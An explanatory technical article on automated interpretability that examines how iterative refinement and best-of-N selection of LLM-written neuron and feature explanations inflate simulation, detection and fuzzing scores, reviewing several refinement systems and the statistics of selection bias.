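# Score inflation when automated interpreters repeatedly revise explanations against activation data

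## How explanations of neurons and features are written and scored

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe in words what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. It took its current shape in 2023, when OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2, and to score each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's behaviour. Many later systems repeatedly revise and rescore an explanation, then keep the version with the best score. That score tends to be higher than the same explanation would get on texts not used to choose it. This excess is score inflation. A similar problem occurs in statistics when people search a dataset for a striking result and then cite the same dataset as evidence for it.

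### Neurons, features and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers in each layer. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. Neurons are hard to explain because most of them respond to several unrelated patterns.

Recent work therefore often explains features instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite the model's internal state $x$ as a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild $x$ from that list. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version as

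$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}},$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The left term punishes a bad reconstruction and the right term punishes activity, so the network learns to get by with few active entries. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in the model's internal state. A typical SAE has tens of thousands of features or more, with a few dozen active at any token.

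Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". On "Please don't stop the music", its activation might be 7 on the token "stop" and 0 everywhere else. On "The bus stop is on the left", it would be 0 throughout. A good explanation might be "the word 'stop' after a negated verb". "The word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

### From activations to an explanation

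Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model being studied over 10 million tokens of web text and record every feature's activations. For each feature, they give an interpreter (a language model) 40 excerpts in which the feature is active, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked. The interpreter then writes a short description of the feature.

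The choice of excerpts shown to the interpreter matters a good deal. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), OpenAI's original method used the 20 most activating texts out of 50,000. Paulo and colleagues found that top examples alone tend to produce narrow explanations. For one feature, they produced an explanation about buffers as things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on the detection score defined below. Examples from the whole range of activations produced an explanation that also covered "buff" and "Buffy" and scored 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample confused the interpreter, and the top examples did far better.

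### Three scores

To score an explanation, a second language model (the scorer) reads it alongside some texts and tries to predict where the feature is active. The three common scores differ in what the scorer predicts.

For a **simulation score**, the scorer predicts an activation for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_i$ and the predictions $\hat{a}_i$, over all tokens of all texts together:

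$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_i-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat{a}_i-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}.$$

A correlation of 1 means that the predictions have an exact, increasing linear relation to the true activations, and 0 means no linear relation. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score. If the true activations are all either 0 or 7, a scorer that predicts 0 for every 0 and 14 for every 7 still gets a 1.

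For a **detection score**, the scorer sees whole texts and answers yes or no: is the feature active somewhere in this one? The usual summary is balanced accuracy,

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating texts answered yes}}{\text{all activating texts}} + \frac{\text{non-activating texts answered no}}{\text{all non-activating texts}}\right).$$

Here are ten invented texts for the "stop" feature, with the answers a sensible scorer would give under two flawed explanations.

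| Text | Feature active? | Answer under "the word 'stop'" | Answer under "'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop the music | yes | yes | yes |
| I can't stop laughing | yes | yes | no |
| Don't stop until you reach the gate | yes | yes | yes |
| We can't stop the leak | yes | yes | no |
| Whatever happens, don't stop | yes | yes | yes |
| The bus stop is on the left | no | yes | no |
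| They made a short stop in Leeds | no | yes | no |
| The recipe needs two eggs | no | no | no |
| Profits rose last quarter | no | no | no |
| He painted the fence green | no | no | no |

The broad explanation fits all five activating texts and correctly excludes three of the other five, so its score is $\tfrac12(5/5+3/5)=0.8$. The narrow one fits three of the activating texts and excludes all of the other five, so its score is also $\tfrac12(3/5+5/5)=0.8$. A scorer that flipped a coin for each text would average 0.5.

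Balanced accuracy gives activating and non-activating texts equal weight, so a scorer can't do well just by giving the more common answer. EleutherAI, a research group that released an early open-source version of these tools in 2024, tested each feature on 50 activating and 20 non-activating texts. A scorer that always answered yes would be right on 71% of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. On natural text, where most features are rarely active, plain accuracy instead favors answering no. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives formulas which imply that randomly changing some of an explanation's yes answers to no raises plain accuracy whenever false alarms outnumber hits. The same change raises balanced accuracy only if the explanation was already doing worse than chance.

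A **fuzzing score** tests an explanation on individual tokens. The scorer sees texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the explanation. In some texts the feature is active on the marked tokens, and in others the wrong tokens are marked. The score is again the balanced accuracy of these judgments.

These scores can differ widely for the same explanation. Paulo and colleagues report a feature explained as URLs containing query parameters, with a fuzzing score of 0.97 and a simulation score of 0.19. Fuzzing requires recognising a marked link, while simulation requires the harder task of working out which part of the link the feature is active on. A detection score of 0.8 also need not mean the same thing in every paper. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) computes detection and fuzzing scores as an area under a curve (the chance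 that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one) rather than as balanced accuracy.

### One round of refinement, and three sets of texts

Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring a feature by detection costs about a sixth as much as the cheaper form of simulation. The lower cost makes it practical to score many drafts. OpenAI had already raised scores by revising explanations using counterexamples, and *NeuronScope* (2026) also revises them using feedback from activations.

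In an example round, the interpreter looks at some texts and activations and proposes "the word 'stop'". The scorer applies this explanation to the ten texts above, and the system computes a score of 0.8. The system returns the score to the interpreter, perhaps also noting that the bus stop was a false alarm. The interpreter then proposes "'stop' after 'don't'", which also gets 0.8. It next tries "'stop' after a negated verb", which gets 1.0, and the loop ends. The loop has worked here because the last explanation is the best of the three, but this result doesn't show whether that explanation would also get 1.0 on ten new texts.

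We distinguish three sets of texts. The **evidence set** contains the texts and activations that the interpreter is given. The **selection set** contains the texts whose scores guide revisions or determine which explanation is chosen. The **final set** is scored only once, after the explanation is frozen. The evidence and selection sets can overlap, and in some revision loops they are identical, but the final set must not share texts with either.

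Texts outside the evidence set are usually called "held-out", which is a fair description in a single-pass pipeline. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws its explanation texts and its evaluation texts from separate articles, about 500,000 tokens of each. If one model writes one description and another tests it once, the evaluation articles serve as a final test set. But if the interpreter receives the score and tries again, its next explanation depends on those articles through the score, even though it hasn't read them. After twenty rounds, the highest-scoring explanation is whichever wording happened to suit the evaluation articles best, so they have become a selection set. Writing twenty explanations at once and keeping the top scorer has the same effect.

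This ambiguity is long-standing in machine learning. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, because most papers had used the validation images both to develop and to test their models.

### Three ways a good score can mislead

Write $\hat{e}$ for the winning explanation. **Score inflation** is

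$$S_{\text{selection}}(\hat{e}) - \mathbb{E}\big[S_{\text{new}}(\hat{e})\big],$$

its score on the selection set minus the score it would get on average over new texts drawn the same way. With the ten texts above, each answer is worth 0.1. If the scorer wavers on "Whatever happens, don't stop", then a rewording that tips it from no to yes gains 0.1 on this set and perhaps nothing anywhere else. A loop that keeps the best of many wordings will collect such gains. There is plenty of noise to collect, too: van der Ben and colleagues found that for simulation, detection and another sequence-level score, the ten top-scoring features on one random draw of texts overlapped with the top ten on another draw about as much as chance would predict.

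A good score can also fail to carry over when the kind of text changes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT, a language model from Google. Among Quora questions, these were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, they were about dated historical events, and in a collection of novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. An explanation based on the Quora questions could accurately predict the neuron's activations on new Quora questions, with no score inflation, and still fail on Wikipedia.

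So a drop on new data is not by itself proof of inflation. Recht and colleagues make the point with a decomposition. Restated for scores, with $D$ the original source of texts, $D'$ the new source and $S_D$ the average score over a source, it reads

$$S_{\text{selection}} - S_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{selection}} - S_D)}_{\text{inflation}} + \underbrace{(S_D - S_{D'})}_{\text{change of text}} + \underbrace{(S_{D'} - S_{\text{new}})}_{\text{chance in the new sample}}.$$

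"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" reports that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on a newly built ImageNet test set. The paper attributes most of the drop to slightly harder images rather than to score inflation from a decade of reusing the original test set, because the ranking of the models barely changed and later models kept all of their gains.

The remaining problem is **scorer exploitation**, where gains persist on new texts but come from the scorer's biases or the way the test is built. Suppose the five non-activating texts in the table were random excerpts. Almost none would contain "stop", so the too-broad explanation would score 1.0, and about 1.0 on every new set built the same way. In fuzzing, the number of marks in a text can reveal whether it is wrongly marked. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing runs on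 Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, and found that wrongly marked texts had 3.6 marks on average, against 1.9 for correctly marked ones. A rule that only counts marks, given the number in the wrongly marked texts, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored those runs. Chen found no sign that these scorers were using the count, so the existing scores aren't necessarily corrupt. But a loop that tries enough wordings might find one that leads the scorer to use a cue like this.

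Score inflation is the main concern for a refined explanation, because it comes from scoring an explanation on the same data used to select it. It is also the easiest of these problems to address, because testing on new texts drawn the same way reveals it. New texts don't help with the other two problems, since new Quora questions still come only from Quora, and a new fuzzing set generated by the same code has the same surplus of marks.

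### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model works. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) divides faithfulness into two claims. The observational claim is that the neuron is active on all and only the inputs that the explanation describes. The causal claim is that the model uses the neuron to represent that concept, so changing the activation changes the output accordingly. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of OpenAI's explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8. The neurons were active in 64% of the cases where the explanations predicted activity, and the explanations predicted half of the cases where the neurons were active. In the causal tests, they found no evidence that the neurons played the role described.

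(Some authors use the word more narrowly. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, reserve "faithfulness" for the causal part and measure it by how far changing a feature's activation can push the model towards producing text about the concept.)

Simulation, detection and fuzzing scores test only an explanation's observational claim, and only on texts like those in the test. That claim can be right even when the causal claim is wrong. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ranked 90 SAEs by a detection-style score and again by how well their features could steer a model's output. The rank correlation was about 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no association. This evidence is indirect because it compares whole SAEs rather than single explanations, but it gives little reason to expect that an explanation that predicts activations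 well will also describe what the feature does.

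## Refinement systems and the data behind their reported scores

Researchers began revising explanations against activation data almost as soon as they had automated writing them. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write new sentences that fit an existing explanation, ran them through the model being explained, and returned the activations to GPT-4, which could then correct an explanation that was too broad. In 2024, Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, had a language model write several descriptions of each neuron, scored them all, and kept the one with the highest score. This method is called best-of-k selection, where k is the number of candidates. Newer systems usually combine revision and selection, using earlier results to guide the next explanation and a score or ranking to choose the final one.

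How far to trust a published score from such a system depends on what feedback the interpreter receives, how many candidates the system scores, how it picks the winner, and whether the reported score comes from data that played no part in that choice. A score from such data has no inflation, however hard the system searched. Otherwise, the first three factors give a rough idea of how much inflation there could be, since more feedback and more candidates leave more room for it.

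### Fixed texts and new experiments

Some refinement loops score every draft on the same texts, and *NeuronScope* appears to work this way. A wording that happens to suit a few of those texts keeps its advantage in every later comparison, and later revisions can build on it.

Other loops run new experiments in each round. A language model writes texts based on the current explanation, and the system checks whether the feature responds as predicted. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to SAE features, and *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde, 2026) applies it to features that are hard to interpret. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which also searches for features worth explaining. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI,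 which explains a feature's effects on the model's output as well as its causes. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for image models, using generated pictures instead of texts. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses activation feedback to train the interpreter itself.

When each round uses new texts, a revision can't score higher by fitting the quirks of the old ones. But a system that keeps its best round still favours rounds whose texts happened to produce high scores. The test texts also depend on the explanation. Given "'stop' after 'don't'", a language model will write sentences containing "don't stop". The feature will respond to all of them, so the test won't show that it also responds to "can't stop".

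| System | Feedback to the interpreter | Candidates scored | What picks the winner | Is the reported score from data untouched by that choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuronScope* | Earlier explanations, ranked by score | Up to 40 revisions of each starting explanation | Highest simulation score | Not stated; the paper describes one held-out set |
| DAFI, from Liu and colleagues | Scores and the evidence behind them | Up to 10 rounds; number per round not stated | Passing all three criteria, then the scores | No; the scores are those of the chosen round |
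| InterpAgent, from Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Weakest metrics and failed tests | One original and up to 4 revisions | Best average rank on seven metrics | No; the reported win rate uses the same ranking |
| SAGE, from Han and colleagues | Activations on new test texts | 4 or 10 starting explanations, plus revisions | A language model accepts or rejects each one, then combines those it accepted | Yes, for predictive accuracy |
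| *Multi-shot AutoInterp* | Activations on new texts | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract |
| LINE, from Zaigrajew and colleagues | Earlier concepts and their activations | 21 | Highest mean activation on five generated pictures | Yes, though the main benchmark uses the same picture generator |
| *SAEExplainer* | Training examples sorted by activation | Several per feature | An activation check, which selects training examples | Depends on which features the test holds back |

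### Forty candidates and one held-out set

NeuronScope starts with texts that strongly activate a neuron. GPT-4o drafts an explanation, and the system splits it into separate patterns, typically two to five per neuron. The system then refines each pattern's explanation in up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o writes eight candidates, a simulator predicts activations from each, and the system keeps the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the true activations. The system can therefore test up to 40 candidates for a single pattern.

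The prompt for the reviser, GPT-4o, contains only a short instruction and a list of earlier explanations ranked by score. GPT-4o never receives the scoring texts, but it can infer from the ranking which kinds of wording score well on them.

In *NeuronScope*, the loop evaluates explanations on "held-out text sequences", the simulator scores candidates on "a held-out set of text exemplars", and the formal definition of the score mentions "a validation split". In machine learning, developers normally use a validation split to make choices. None of these passages mentions a further split for the finished explanations. The authors may well have had one, and the omission doesn't prove inflation. As described, though, the reported scores could come from the same data used to select the explanations.

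The evaluation covered 200 neurons in each of four layers in three language models. Refinement raised the average score in all twelve layers, by about 0.05 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.06 to 0.10 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.10 in Qwen3-4B. The baseline is the same system without the refinement stage. It uses the explanation nearest the centre of each group of similar explanations. Scores play no part in that choice, so the baseline score is not inflated, and any inflation in the refined score adds directly to the measured gain. Selection could produce a large part of the gain if the scores are noisy enough.

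The paper also tracks the mean score of 20 Llama neurons over five rounds. It rises quickly and then levels off, which the authors take as a sign that five rounds are enough. But the best score so far in a series of noisy scores would also rise quickly and level off, even if the explanations weren't improving.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to judge progress from the wording. In the starting explanation, a neuron responds to "faulty code snippets in programming contexts". In the final version, it responds to code with "syntactic or logical flaws", particularly where the context emphasises finding or correcting errors. The added detail about context is testable. The final version also replaces "activates" with "exhibits heightened activation". This change adds no information about the inputs, but it could still change a simulator's predictions and therefore the score.

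### Ten rounds of new prompts

DAFI gives three descriptions of an SAE feature: which inputs activate it, which output tokens it promotes and how the two are related. The Input score tests the first description, so it is the closest counterpart to the scores discussed so far. A language model reads the current description and writes some prompts that should activate the feature. It also writes boundary prompts, which are close in meaning but shouldn't activate it, an idea from Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. Let Act be the share of the first group on which the feature's activation exceeds a threshold, and Bnd the share of the second group on which it doesn't. The Input score is their harmonic mean,

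$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2\,\text{Act}\cdot\text{Bnd}}{\text{Act}+\text{Bnd}}.$$

With Act at 1 and Bnd at 0.6, for example, the score is 0.75, a little below the ordinary average of 0.8.

Liu and colleagues don't state how many prompts go into each share, but their results are consistent with five of each kind. For every layer, the average of Act or Bnd over 50 features is a multiple of 0.004, as expected if each feature's share is a multiple of 0.2. Raising the pass mark for both shares from 0.7 to 0.8 also leaves the overall pass rates unchanged, as expected if no share can fall between 0.6 and 0.8. If so, a single prompt changes Act or Bnd by 0.2.

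After each test, the agent checks which of the three descriptions failed, makes the smallest repair the evidence supports and tests again, for up to ten rounds. The input description passes if Act and Bnd are both at least 0.8. The loop stops when all three descriptions pass. If they never do, the agent may run to the limit or give up earlier, and it then returns its best round. It ranks rounds first by whether all three descriptions pass and then by their scores. The reported scores are the ones the chosen round received during the loop. The agent may also select among hypotheses within each round. The instructions for a comparison agent with a nine-step pipeline like DAFI's refer to the "best input hypothesis", which suggests that there are several.

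DAFI writes new prompts when it retests an input description, so the description can't gradually fit one fixed set of texts. But the agent usually reruns only the parts that failed, so a description that passes by luck keeps its pass, while one that fails by luck gets another chance on new prompts. The published changes look like what such a rule would produce. Across 250 features, the lower of Act and Bnd rose for 88, stayed the same for 161 and fell for one. If every finished description had been retested on new prompts, perhaps five of each kind, the lower score would very likely have fallen for more than one feature.

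On 100 features, refinement raised the Input score from 82.1 to 91.4 (out of 100). Some of this is surely real improvement, since the agent sees which prompts failed and can correct the description. But the two scores come from different prompts, and the second comes from a round that the system stopped at or chose partly for its Input score. The comparison with SAGE, whose explanations scored 78.3 on this test, has the same problem, because DAFI used the Input score to guide its search and SAGE didn't.

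For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on the same 25 features under two budgets. With a tight budget, it used 3.1 million tokens per feature and reached an Input score of 84.0. Without that limit, it used 13.3 million and reached 94.0, and the number of features passing all three criteria rose from 2 to 19. More attempts will produce both better descriptions and luckier prompts, and these scores don't separate the two effects.

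DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that runs DAFI, also helps to score the output description and the relation between input and output. In the paper, a second judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored these two parts again. It agreed with the original pass decisions 87.1% of the time for the output score and 80.4% for the relation. However, GPT-5.6-Sol received the same evidence as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the comparison tests the choice of judge but would not reveal a description fitted too closely to that evidence. The comparison also leaves out the Input score.

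Liu and colleagues found and fixed one weakness in the output score. The first version rewarded a description for covering the tokens the feature promotes, but they found it "easy to game" because a very broad description could cover every token. Later versions subtract points when a description also covers tokens the feature suppresses.

DAFI can also store successful repairs as reusable "skills" and apply them to later features. It built up these skills over 120 training features and was tested on the same 50 held-out features at the start and after every 20 training features. The share of held-out features passing all three criteria rose from 58% to 92%, while the average number of rounds fell from 4.00 to 2.42. None of the skills come from the held-out features, but DAFI still runs its usual loop on each one and reports the chosen round. The rise is therefore good evidence that the skills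 help DAFI meet its own criteria on new features, but it doesn't show how many of those descriptions would pass again on new prompts. Testing the same 50 features seven times would add to any inflation only if someone had used the results to choose among sets of skills, and the paper describes no such choice.

### A win rate close to chance

InterpAgent writes 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 controls that shouldn't. It scores each explanation on seven metrics, including versions of the detection and fuzzing scores, and averages the explanation's ranks across them. The agent then revises the explanation up to four times. To measure the benefit, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando count how often a revision, rather than the original, ranks first. This happened for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini as the interpreter, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They conclude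 that refinement consistently beats the original explanation.

But the original is competing against four revisions. If all five explanations were equally good and chance decided the order, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are about what chance would give. Claude's result covers only 60 features, and the original came first for 10 of them, against 12 expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first for 36.6% of features, well above the 20% expected, so its revisions seem to have been worse than the original on average. (The chance level would be lower than 80% if many loops had stopped early. That seems unlikely, because the fourth revision came first for 13% to 23% of features in every run.)

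The revisions may still be useful. One of the paper's case studies concerns a feature whose original explanation mentions knowledge and understanding of technology. All four revisions add that the text is informal French, which the authors identify as the main thing the feature responds to. That looks like a real improvement, but a win rate isn't a good way to measure it. Comparing the original directly with the chosen revision on new prompts would be much more informative.

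The same case study shows how noisy the ranking can be. Two of the revisions are nearly identical in meaning, both describing informal French syntax and colloquial phrases in discussions of technology. One of the seven metrics, Cohen's d, is the difference between the feature's mean activation on the two groups of prompts, measured in standard deviations. It was 2.53 for one revision and −0.72 for the other. Cohen's d depends only on the activations, not on how anyone reads the explanation, so this gap must come from differences in the test texts. A ranking based partly on such numbers will often place one explanation above another because of the examples that happened to accompany it.

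### Testing the winner on other data

SAGE separates the selection of explanations from at least one of its final tests. It begins with the ten texts that most activate a feature and several possible explanations. A language model writes a new text to test each explanation, and the system measures the feature's activation on it. The model then accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it or tries another test. Once every explanation has been accepted or rejected, or the loop reaches its limit, the model combines the accepted ones into a final description.

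Han and colleagues evaluate this description in two ways. Predictive accuracy is a simulation-style correlation on recorded texts with high, medium and low activations. These texts are distinct from the ones used to generate the first explanations, and the procedure as described does not use them to accept or reject an explanation, so they qualify as a final set. Generative accuracy measures how often new sentences written from the description activate the feature at more than half of its highest activation in the original ten texts.

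Over twelve combinations of model and layer, with ten features each, SAGE's explanations beat the existing ones on Neuronpedia by an average of 0.07 in predictive accuracy and 0.28 in generative accuracy. The larger gain is on the test that more closely resembles the loop's own experiments. The test sentences are new, so this isn't score inflation, but generative accuracy covers only half of what a good explanation should do, because it doesn't measure whether the description leaves out other activating texts. An overly narrow description such as "'stop' after 'don't'" would score perfectly. The gain of 0.07 is therefore better evidence that SAGE's descriptions fit the features as a whole.

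Han and colleagues tested SAGE with 5, 10 and 15 starting explanations, found predictive accuracies of 0.648, 0.664 and 0.667, and chose 10 as the default, though elsewhere they give the number as 4. If they ran this comparison on the same features and texts as the main evaluation, the choice gave SAGE a very small advantage, since there were only three options and their scores were similar.

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* has a similar design, in which agents form hypotheses, test them on new sequences and use the activations to revise them. The authors report 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than current methods on features that are difficult to interpret. It is unclear from the abstract whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, and whether the authors used the test data to help choose the explanations. If they classed features as difficult because earlier explanations had scored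 badly, some of those scores were probably low by chance and would rise on new texts even if the explanations were no better. By contrast, the agent in *Automating interpretability with agents* only matched EleutherAI's standard pipeline.

LINE shows why new data may not be enough if it comes from the same source. It starts with ten candidate labels for a neuron in an image model, made up of the five ImageNet classes that activate the neuron most and five random ones. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposes a new concept, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produces five pictures of it, and the concept's score is the neuron's mean activation on them. A final step proposes a more general concept based on the top three. The concept with the highest of the 21 scores becomes the neuron's label, and for about a quarter of neurons it is one that the language model proposed. With only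 five pictures per concept, an unusually good batch could easily determine the label when scores are close.

Zaigrajew and colleagues report scores on the CoSy benchmark, rather than this winning score, as their main result. CoSy generates pictures of the finished label and measures how well the neuron's activations distinguish them from control images. LINE averages 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, and the next best method averages 0.84. But CoSy and LINE both generate images with Stable Diffusion XL, so a label could win because of how that model draws it and keep that advantage in the benchmark.

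The authors recognised this problem and tested for it. When they used a different image generator in LINE, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. They also ran a test without generated images, correlating each neuron's activations on an image dataset with another model's estimates of how well each image matches the label. LINE again had the highest overall average, 0.047, but another method, Describe-and-Dissect, was close behind at 0.041. A software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect on two of the six models. On the other four, it averages 0.058 and LINE 0.056, although LINE leads on CoSy for the same four models by 0.95 to 0.83. LINE therefore has a clear lead only on CoSy, which resembles LINE's own search.

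### Training the interpreter on the winners

*SAEExplainer* moves selection earlier, to the training of its interpreter. The interpreter writes several explanations for each feature, and the system checks them against real activations. Explanations that pass become positive training examples, while plausible ones that fail become negative examples, and the interpreter is trained to prefer the former. An explanation that passes by luck produces a misleading training example rather than an inflated score.

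If the trained interpreter then writes one explanation for a feature that wasn't in its training data, the score isn't inflated, because nobody chose that explanation for its score. This is true even though the training involved a great deal of selection. For a feature that was in the training data, the interpreter may have learned wordings that suit the texts used for feedback, so only a score on other texts would be reliable. Even that score would show only how well the interpreter explains features it was trained on. Measuring how well it explains features in general requires new features as well as new texts.

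## How much a score can rise through selection alone

NeuronScope can score up to 40 revisions of one explanation, and its average gains from refinement are about 0.05 to 0.10. If all 40 revisions were equally good, their average scores on new texts would be the same, but the system would still report a gain because it keeps the highest of 40 noisy scores. The size of that gain depends on how noisy the scores are and how many revisions are scored.

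### The best of N equally good explanations

Write the selection-set score of explanation $i$ as

$$S_i = q_i + c + d_i.$$

Here $q_i$ is the average score explanation $i$ would get on new texts drawn the same way. The term $c$ is luck that all the candidates share. For instance, if the selection set contains unusually clear examples, every explanation scores a little higher. The term $d_i$ is luck specific to one explanation, such as a borderline text that happens to suit its wording. Both terms average to zero over many possible selection sets.

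Keeping the highest score doesn't favour a high $c$, because $c$ is the same for every candidate. It does favour a high $d_i$. If the candidates are equally good, and their $d_i$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation (SD) $\sigma$, the winner's expected inflation is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i d_i\big] = \sigma\, m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1.

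| Candidates, $N$ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation, in noise SDs | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.16 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Much of the inflation comes from the first few candidates. Five candidates produce more than half as much inflation as 40, and going from 40 to 1,000 adds only another 50%.

For 40 candidates, the expected inflation is 2.16 SDs of noise. Selection alone would therefore raise the score by 0.05 if the noise SD were 0.023, and by 0.10 if it were 0.046. This is a small amount of noise. In a detection test with 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts, each answer changes the score by 0.01, so an SD of 0.023 to 0.046 equals two to five answers.

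The result depends on some assumptions. Normal noise is reasonable for a score that averages over many texts, though less so for scores close to 1, which have little room to rise. Independence is more doubtful. Forty rewordings of "'stop' after a negated verb" will mostly succeed and fail on the same texts, so most of their luck is shared. If the total noise in each score has SD $s$, and the noise in any two scores has correlation $\rho$, then the part that differs between candidates has SD $s\sqrt{1-\rho}$, and the expected inflation is

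$$s\sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_N.$$

With $s=0.10$ and 40 candidates, the expected rise from selection alone is 0.22 if the noise is independent but only 0.07 if the correlation is 0.9. So luck inflates the score less in a loop that makes tiny edits than in one that tries very different explanations, even if both score 40 candidates on the same texts.

The candidates also won't be equally good in practice. Suppose that their true scores $q_i$ vary normally with SD $\tau$. The winner's score then exceeds the average candidate's by $m_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ in expectation, and this gain divides into

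$$\underbrace{m_N\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{real improvement}} + \underbrace{m_N\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{inflation}}.$$

The share of the gain due to noise is $\sigma^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, which doesn't depend on the number of candidates. If real differences ($\tau$) and noise ($\sigma$) are the same size, half of the gain is real. For a given amount of noise, inflation is greatest when the candidates are equally good, since a clearly better explanation will score highest even without favorable noise. So 2.16 SDs is an upper estimate for this kind of search.

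### Why more features don't help

Averaging over hundreds of neurons reduces noise but doesn't remove the inflation from selection, because choosing the highest-scoring candidate biases each neuron's score upward. With a noise SD of 0.03 and 40 equally good candidates, each neuron's winning score would be too high by 0.065 on average. Over 200 neurons, the average inflation would still be 0.065, give or take about 0.001. A larger sample would only estimate the inflated average more precisely, and a significance test comparing refined with unrefined scores would find an overwhelming difference even though the explanations were equally good.

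Consistency across layers and models has the same weakness. *NeuronScope* reports gains that barely vary from layer to layer in Llama and Qwen, and interprets this as a sign that refinement contributes a great deal. That may be right, but selecting from the same number of candidates with similar noise would also produce similar gains in every layer. Telling the two apart would require knowing how noisy the scores are or scoring the selected explanations again on new texts.

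### How noisy the scores are

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores depend on the texts that happen to be sampled. For each of 239 features in Pythia-160M and 159 in Apertus-8B, both language models, they made five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activated the feature most. For each draw, a language model wrote a new explanation, which another call to a language model then scored. Their main measure is the intraclass correlation,

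$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. An ICC of 1 would mean that each feature gets the same score in every draw. At 0, a feature's score in one draw is no guide to its score in the next.

Simulation scores had essentially no reliability, with an ICC of −0.02 for Pythia and −0.05 for Apertus. Detection scores were only slightly more reliable, at 0.18 and 0.07.

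The explanations also changed between draws, so not all of this should be treated as scoring noise. One Pythia feature got "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" in one draw, with a simulation score of −0.32, and "Technical questions or discussions, often from forums" in another, with 0.71. These are different claims about the feature, and one may be better than the other.

For another feature, 2208, the explanations barely changed. Three of the five draws produced the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", which scored 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the texts used for scoring rather than from the explanations.

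The average score over all features also changed a great deal between draws. For Pythia, the five averages were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12, and for Apertus they were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. If chance affected each feature independently, an average over 239 features should vary by only about 0.02. The two models also follow the same pattern, so something about each draw probably affected every feature in the same way. The order of the texts is one possible cause, if the scorer tends to give higher numbers to texts in certain positions. Four of the five scores for feature 2208 are within 0.1 of the average for their draw, so most of this feature's instability is part of the common shift.

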